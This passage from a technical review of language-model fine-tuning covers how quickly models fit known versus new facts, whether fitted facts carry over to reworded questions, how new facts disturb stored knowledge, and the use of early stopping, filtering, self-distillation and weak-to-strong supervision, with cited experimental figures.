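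These figures would probably be higher for the Park Rapids question. Dai and colleagues' models had to combine two newly taught facts, whereas a model may already know the seat of Hubbard County from pretraining. Some of their questions, such as which gene is expressed in embryos, also had many right answers, so the training examples gave the model only some of them.

Reasoning questions give similar results. In *FineTuneBench*, models memorized the weights of invented people and then answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given person weighed more than 150 pounds. The best improvement was from 38% to 45%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing. No model improved on questions that compared two people. Jan and colleagues' question-trained models scored 21 to 30% on questions that applied the facts in a broader setting. Step-by-step reasoning helps in some cases. It raised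 accuracy on two-step questions from 12% to 39% for Dai and colleagues' largest Qwen model, but only from 8% to 13% for the smallest.

Every test needs a baseline from facts the model knew before fine-tuning. If the model correctly answers only 40% of two-step questions about these Known facts, then 35% on newly fitted facts is close to the baseline. A single question is too noisy to judge a fact by, so it is better to ask several rewordings.

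Tirumala and colleagues found that models memorize nouns and numbers in running text sooner than verbs and adjectives. But when Zhao and colleagues tested a model on new questions, they found numerical facts consistently harder to teach than other facts. The model's wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but an experimenter shouldn't assume that a model can use a number because it fit that number early.

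### Memorized facts that the model cannot use

A model that fails these tests may still have stored the fact. Dai and colleagues tested this with self-patching, which copies the model's internal representation of a name from one layer into another while the model answers. Patching adds no new information, so any improvement must come from what the model has already stored or computed. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised two-step accuracy from 12% to 50%. They conclude that fine-tuning stores the fact in layers where the model can recite it, but does not bring it to the middle layers that combine facts.

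The 50% figure is an upper bound, because a question counted as solved if any pair of layers worked, which gave each question hundreds of attempts. A control that patched in the representation from an unrelated question reached 19%, but it tried only one layer at a time, so it had far fewer chances to succeed by luck.

Their training experiment is better evidence because it has no such advantage. They added a term to the loss that pulls the middle-layer representation of a name toward a later one, and then tested the models without patching. Two-step accuracy nearly doubled in two Qwen models, from 8.5% to 16.6% and from 9.6% to 18.7%, while recall hardly changed. But the models still got most two-step questions wrong, so the explanation accounts for only part of the problem.

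Wu and colleagues showed that models can learn to use rote-memorized facts with little further training. After the model had memorized its facts with the meaningless token, they trained it for one epoch on 50 facts per relation, using a single ordinary question wording. Accuracy on new wordings rose from 36% to 76%. With 100 facts and ten wordings, it reached 95%. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. For facts left out of this second stage, which the model could only have learned in the first, the probability of the right answer to the training question rose from 0.18 to 0.79.

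More thorough memorization made this work better. The table gives results for the facts about authors, with one epoch of second-stage training on 50 of them.

| Epochs of rote training | Recall with the meaningless token | Accuracy on new wordings after the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

So a model's failure to answer a reworded question can be temporary. The results also complicate the test from the previous section, in which the experimenter trains the model on some facts and checks for others. That test shows that the model had stored a fact before the latest round of training, but it can't show that the fact came from pretraining if an earlier round of fine-tuning included it.

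### Predicting carry-over before training

Researchers can predict some carry-over without fine-tuning the model. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, built new facts on old ones. They took a relation, such as which continent a place is in, and gave every answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then taught the model that Paris goes with "crab", without explaining the rule, and tested whether it would also give "crab" for Munich.

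Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers from the model's representations of the subjects. For example, a place's continent is linearly readable if a weighted sum of those internal values is enough to tell European places from Asian ones. They did this for 70 relations in 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, readability correlated with later accuracy on held-out subjects at 0.87 to 0.92. When they repeated the experiment on one model with new labels and random seeds, the three correlations were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

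How well the model could state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after adjusting for this, for the numbers of answers and training subjects, and for how often the subjects appear in pretraining text. These correlations compare whole relations, so they don't show what happens with any one fact. The probe helped explain individual errors, though less strongly. Its top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the models' mistakes, compared with 8.8% when the mistakes were shuffled among subjects.

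Every model reached 100% accuracy on its training subjects, whether or not the relation carried over, so final training accuracy didn't distinguish the two cases. Mehri and Schütze didn't report fitting times, but their design suggests another way for new content to fit fast. Once the model has learned that European places go with "crab", it can give the right answer for a European city it hasn't trained on yet. The label is new, but the model already has the grouping by continent from pretraining, so it would fit the example early, and the answer would carry over to other questions.

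### Are elicitation and new learning different in kind?

This mixture of old structure and new labels fits a more general argument by Zhao and colleagues. They argue that customizing a model's behavior and teaching it facts are not distinct kinds of training, although developers often say that fine-tuning is good at the first and bad at the second. Teaching a model to write British English shades into teaching it to write as a British person would, then to act as an athlete who plays for England, and then to act as if England had won a particular World Cup, by which point the model has learned a fact about a match.

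They began with an apparent contrast. After they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro to write in ten tones, a second model matched its responses to the tones with 96% accuracy, whereas the Wikipedia training had produced only 11% accuracy on factual questions. They then varied the conditions that differed between these two experiments, in about 4,000 combinations of training and testing. They kept only test questions that the model could answer reliably when the information was in its prompt.

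Several conditions made a large difference. Training on questions and answers worked much better than training on articles, even for filling in blanks in an article. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though training increased in proportion. Numbers were harder than categories, and models struggled to use new facts in reasoning even after training on similar examples. But it made no significant difference whether the facts concerned a real subject, a fictional one or a character the model was meant to play. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the format, quantity and type of information explain the gap between teaching style and teaching facts.

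A defender of the speed test can accept all of this, because Zhao and colleagues varied what the facts were about, not whether the model had already stored them. They wrote the facts in contradictory pairs, such as two different totals for the yellow cards that one referee had issued, so the model can't have known both to be true. Their comparison of real subjects with invented characters is therefore mostly between two sets of new facts. They also measured accuracy after training, not how long each example took to fit.

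The best evidence that fitting known facts differs in kind from fitting new ones comes from Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only training. In the same run and with the same format, this training brought out nearly all the known facts but taught almost none of the new ones. None of Zhao and colleagues' factors explains a difference that large. But the larger models did learn new facts this way, so the distinction does not hold for all models.

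The defender's reply preserves the distinction between stored and new content, but it doesn't justify every use of the speed test. If the Known examples in a dataset mostly teach a tone and the Unknown ones mostly contain dates, the model may fit the Known ones sooner for the reasons Zhao and colleagues identify. The two groups have to match in format and type of information, as well as in item difficulty.

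### Reading speed and carry-over together

The table combines fitting speed with results on the reworded and altered questions. "Fast" means fast relative to Known examples in the same run, after correcting for the starting probability. The harder tests are less suitable here because models often fail them even on facts they know well.

| | Carries over | Does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Probably elicitation if Known examples are common in the dataset. Otherwise new content that fits a stored pattern, or a model that learns new facts in a few exposures. | A shortcut or quick memorization, especially with a frequent answer, a small dataset or a high optimizer learning rate. |
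| **Slow** | Probably new learning. Otherwise a known fact that the model had stored weakly or had to give in an unfamiliar format. | Probably memorization. Otherwise a stored fact that the model can't yet use, or an error in the reference answer. |

Only a fast fit that carries over to reworded questions supports the claim that fine-tuning elicited a fact the model already knew. The experimenter can test that claim by also training the model on an invented twin of the fact. If the model fits the twin just as quickly and also answers reworded questions about it, the speed shows how easily the model learns new facts and isn't evidence that it knew the original. When a fast fit doesn't carry over, the experimenter should count how often the same answer occurs in the training set before drawing any conclusion about the fact.

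For a slow fit that carries over, testing the original model can help to decide between the two readings. If it answers correctly under other wordings or after some reasoning, that suggests it already knew the fact but had trouble recalling it. For a slow fit that doesn't carry over, Wu and colleagues' second stage provides a check that takes little compute. It trains the model for one epoch on other facts from the same relation, in ordinary wording. If the model can then answer reworded questions about the original fact, it had stored more than the training question, though it may have learned the fact during fine-tuning.

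## Using the gap to stop training, filter data and handle weak labels

The time a model takes to fit a single example is weak evidence about that example, but group averages are good enough for many fine-tuning decisions about whole datasets, such as when to stop, which examples to leave out and which to put last. If the model fits most Known examples before most Unknown ones, training can end after it has brought out stored facts and before it has added many new ones. The benefit of stopping then depends on how the new facts affect the old ones.

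### What new facts cost

Gekhman and colleagues estimated the cost with a linear regression. After every epoch on every mixture, they recorded the model's test accuracy and counted the Known and Unknown training examples it had fitted. The result was

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known fitted / all training examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown fitted / all training examples)

with an R² of 0.86. In a half-and-half mixture, fitting all the Known examples adds 3.65 points, and fitting all the Unknown ones takes away 4.15. The measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs, almost exactly the predicted drop. On seven relations that did not appear in the training data, the coefficients were less than half as large (+3.2 and −3.0), but the damage was still there.

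The number of fitted Unknown examples rises with training time, so the regression can't show whether the new facts or the extra epochs did the harm. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained again, accuracy barely changed between the best stopping point and epoch 50, so the harm came from the new facts.

It was largest when they trained on Unknown examples alone. The table gives test accuracy by category, in percent.

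| Test questions | Best stopping point | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 37.5 | 25.8 |
| HighlyKnown | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| MaybeKnown | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| WeaklyKnown | 6.5 | 12.2 |
| Unknown | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The model lost 40 points on facts that it had previously given under every prompt.

### Stopping, filtering and relabelling

Early stopping prevented most of this. At the best stopping point, models trained on mixtures with Unknown examples did about as well as models trained on the same mixtures without them, because the models had fitted few of the Unknown examples by then. But early stopping can't make up for a lack of Known examples. *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either known or unknown facts from the same dataset. Even with early stopping, the model trained on unknown facts scored 28.3%, compared with 40.3% for the one trained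 on known facts. Gekhman and colleagues also warn that early stopping may work less well when a training set combines many tasks, each with a different best stopping point.

Filtering out the Unknown examples avoids the timing problem and did not reduce accuracy in the experiments, but labeling requires 170 generated answers per question. An approach that needs less computation would be to train once until development accuracy peaks, drop the examples the model hasn't fitted, and start again from the pretrained model. Some of the dropped examples would be Known, but errors that would be unacceptable when classifying a single example can be acceptable when filtering a dataset.

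Such a filter should remove the slowest examples rather than keep only the fastest, because the best-known facts were not the best training set. At the best stopping point, training on HighlyKnown examples alone gave 40.5% accuracy, and training on MaybeKnown examples alone gave 43.6%. Most of the difference came from MaybeKnown test questions, on which the HighlyKnown-trained model scored 60.1% and the MaybeKnown-trained model 69.9%. Both models scored above 98% on HighlyKnown questions. Training on facts that the model recalls only under some prompts apparently teaches it to recall other facts of that kind. With early stopping, the natural mixture of all four categories did about as well (43.5%), so a modest share of MaybeKnown examples may be enough.

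Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of all the test questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong with the original labels. After 50 epochs it was still 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered, though it answered slightly fewer of them. Relabelling is therefore a good choice when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

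### Why new facts disturb old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspect that training a model on facts that are new to it teaches it a general habit of answering without any basis. Kaplan and colleagues compared this explanation with two others. One is that the model runs out of capacity. The other is interference, in which learning a fact about one name changes the answers for names that the model represents similarly.

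Their results with invented places favor interference as the explanation, since names like Bergadena did far more damage than random identifiers. If the cause were a lack of room, a million random identifiers should have been harmful too. If it were a general habit of guessing, that habit should have appeared with both kinds of name. This second argument is less secure, because random identifiers are easy to recognize and the model could have learned to guess only when it sees one.

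Their simplified memory model gives the size of the disturbance to a stored fact as proportional to

η × √(M × mean squared overlap / d)

where η is the optimizer's learning rate, M is the number of new facts, d is the dimension of the internal representation, and the overlap is between the new subjects and the stored one. The model forgets the fact when the disturbance exceeds its margin, the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival. A hundred times as many new facts multiply the disturbance by ten, but if the overlap is close to zero there is little to multiply. Facts with small margins should go first, which fits the heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as a guide to which facts suffer most, not as a way to calculate how many the model will forget.

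### Learning new facts with less damage

When the new facts are wanted, stopping early and filtering are no help. Kaplan and colleagues instead used self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving away from its own earlier predictions. They trained for one epoch on Known facts, froze a copy of the model as the teacher, and continued on the full mixture with the loss

loss = loss on the training answers + λ × divergence from the teacher's probabilities

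The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They set λ to 1 and computed the divergence at temperature 0.5.

It may seem that this penalty should block new facts, since the teacher gives them almost no probability. A short calculation shows why it doesn't. For a one-token answer, with λ = 1 and temperature 1, the two terms balance when the answer's probability is (1 + p) / 2, where p is the teacher's probability for it. Even when p is close to zero, the new answer ends up at about one half, enough to make it the top answer. Training no longer pushes it toward certainty. (Log-probability curves will level off early for the same reason, so fitting speeds measured with and without self-distillation aren't comparable.)

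The table compares self-distillation with methods that limit changes to the weights, each at its best setting, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Held-out accuracy peaked at about 93%.

| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier snapshot's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, weighted by each parameter's importance (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
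| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation cut the loss in accuracy from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts about as fast as without it. When the teacher was a copy frozen before any fine-tuning, the model learned new facts much more slowly and also did worse on the old ones, probably because the teacher hadn't yet learned the question format. In fine-tuning on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, self-distillation reduced the drop in held-out factual accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7 without making the responses worse.

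### How the damage spreads

In experiments with invented people, Dang and colleagues made one type of fact, such as each person's university, entirely new and kept the other three types known. Accuracy on stored facts of the new type fell by more than half. Accuracy on the other types and on real Wikidata questions fell less.

They then varied the share of new facts within the relation type. When the remaining known facts of that type stayed in the training set, accuracy declined slowly until new facts dominated. When they removed those known facts, even a few new ones reduced accuracy severely. An overall figure such as "5% Unknown" can therefore be misleading. Anyone checking a dataset should count Known and Unknown examples separately for each relation and make sure that no relation has only Unknown ones.

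As the damage appeared, the model paid less attention to the person's name and so relied more on the rest of the question. The damage spread most between questions that shared words. After training on a reasoning task with new facts, the model lost more accuracy on short factual questions, whose wording overlapped heavily with the task, than on other reasoning tasks. Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern across datasets. Models trained on known facts and models trained on unknown facts differed by 9 points on other questions from the same dataset, but by only 1 point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with very different questions.

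Much of the lost knowledge seems to still be in the model but hard to retrieve. When Gong and colleagues put solved examples in the test prompt, the model trained on unknown facts scored 41.6%, up from 28.3%, and its deficit shrank from 12 points to 2. Dang and colleagues got a comparable recovery by changing only the training order, placing a small set of known examples after all the new facts. With 5% known examples the model regained a substantial part of its accuracy, and with 20% it came close to a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy improved even on a type of fact missing from the final examples, so those examples can't have retaught those facts.

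Mixing in known facts throughout training can slow the learning of unknown ones. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained small LoRA adapters on up to 3,000 unknown facts. Adding ten known facts for each unknown one gave the best balance between facts gained and facts lost. But with 3,000 unknown facts, the model learned only 48% of them in ten epochs on this mixture, compared with 98% when it trained on them alone. Each unknown fact appeared equally often in both runs, so a fitting-time cutoff chosen for one mixture may not work for another.

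### Four kinds of weak label

The experiments so far used correct answers. When a weak supervisor provides the labels, some are wrong, and each label can also agree with, add to or contradict what the student has stored, which gives four cases.

| Label | Example | What fitting it does | Expected speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and known | Capital of Toledo District: Punta Gorda | Brings out a stored fact | Fast |
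| Right and new | Benedict: Hubbard County | Adds a fact | Slow |
| Wrong against known | Capital of France: Lyon | Overrides a stored fact | Usually slow |
| Wrong about unknown | Benedict: Cass County | Adds a falsehood | Slow |

Fitting speed can help identify correct labels that the student already knows, but it can't distinguish new truths from new falsehoods. Suppose the student is asked which county Benedict is in, and Hubbard County and Cass County both start at a probability of 0.0004. The log-odds equation gives both a fitting time of 8.8/k, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Sampling doesn't help either, since the student produces neither answer.

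The student can also fit wrong labels quickly. In the earlier example, it gave Belmopan a probability of 0.60 as the capital of Toledo District. If the supervisor also gives Belmopan as the answer, the student has fitted the wrong label before training starts. Fast fitting is evidence that a label matches the student's existing predictions, so it is evidence that the label is correct only to the extent that those predictions are right.

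Suppose, as an invented example, that a filter keeps only the labels a student fits early in training. Of 1,000 weak labels, 600 are correct and match what the student already knows, 150 are correct but new to it, 100 are wrong and contradict what it knows, and 150 are wrong about things it doesn't know. By some early step, the student has fitted 80% of the first group, 5% of the labels that contradict what it knows, and 10% of each of the other two groups. That makes 515 labels, of which 495 are correct, so keeping only these raises label accuracy from 75% to 96%. But the filter also discards 135 of the 150 correct labels that were new to the student. It is therefore useful for eliciting what the student already knows, but not when the student needs the new content.

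Filters based on correctness instead of fitting speed have a related problem. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that simply removing wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, which leaves the student weak on hard ones. Its method improves both the questions and the labels, and on two mathematics benchmarks some students recovered the whole performance gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

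### When students start to copy errors

In the original weak-to-strong experiments of 2023, Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first and then got worse. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, this could happen well before the end of the first epoch. The student had seen no example twice, so it was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels. This change also affects answers to questions outside the training set, so a log of when each training label was fitted can fail to show it.

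Choosing the best stopping step with correct labels shows how much better stopping could help. The paper calls this cheating because a real user would have no such labels. On language tasks, it recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end and 10 more than stopping by weak labels, so stopping by weak labels gained only about 5 points. On a task of predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, cheating gained only about 5 points.

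Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues reduced copying further with an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The extra term made little difference or hurt performance on some tasks, including some where the two models were close in size.

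More recent theory identifies conditions under which a student fits correct labels before wrong ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies small image-style networks on data with an easy signal, a hard signal and noise. The supervisor can learn only the easy signal, so it guesses on examples that contain only the hard one. Many examples contain both signals, and the supervisor labels these correctly. The student learns the hard signal from them and can then correct the supervisor's wrong guesses. The paper proves that, with enough data, there is a training step at which the student fits every correct training label and none of the wrong ones.

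Early stopping matters only in some conditions. In a simulation with 20,000 labels from a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student became almost perfect, then fell back to about the supervisor's level with further training. With 2,000 labels, it beat the supervisor even after fitting every label, including the wrong ones. With 75, it never beat the supervisor.

The theorem is closer to a counterexample than to support for the idea that fast fitting indicates prior knowledge. The student starts from random weights and has no prior knowledge of either signal. It fits the right labels first because they follow a rule that many examples share, while the supervisor's errors are close to random. A supervisor with a consistent bias would also supply a shared rule, which the student could learn just as early. Isolated facts share no such rule, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the student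 to fit true labels first.

The outcome still depends on pretraining, and it can also depend on the number of weak labels. In the experiments in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a well-pretrained student quickly passed its supervisor and then drifted back toward the supervisor's error rate, while a poorly pretrained one never passed it. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives one regime in which the student beats its supervisor only if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range, so adding more can hurt. In another regime, more labels help as long as the student is wide enough.

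### Working without a trusted development set

A practitioner without trusted answers can still watch for damage to stored knowledge. Before training, they can collect several hundred questions that the student answers the same way under all of ten or twenty prompts. During training, they count how many of those answers change. A rise in this count after the student has learned the answer format suggests interference, and is a reason to stop training or add self-distillation. The count will also rise if the weak labels correct a mistake that the student used to make consistently.

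Comparing labels with the original student's answers helps find conflicts. If the student consistently answers Paris and the label is Lyon, someone should check that label first. If the student has no consistent answer, the label is either new information or a new error, and only outside evidence can show which. Self-distillation doesn't solve this, because it lets the student learn false new claims as readily as true ones.

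It is also useful to measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor on fresh questions. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy proves that the student is copying some errors, since a student that was always right would agree only as often as the supervisor was right. This comparison requires an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy, and lower agreement doesn't prove that the student is right.

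A small number of trusted answers can be enough to compare two checkpoints. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 20 points below the ceiling, so recovering another 15% of the gap adds 3 points. If the two checkpoints disagree on 10% of yes-or-no questions, detecting a 3-point difference with 80% probability takes about 860 questions. A person has to check only the 86 or so on which the checkpoints disagree, because the others can't affect the comparison. This works if someone can judge those answers. When the student is more capable than anyone available to check it, those may be the questions that nobody can settle, and neither fitting speed nor any other training curve can replace the missing answers.
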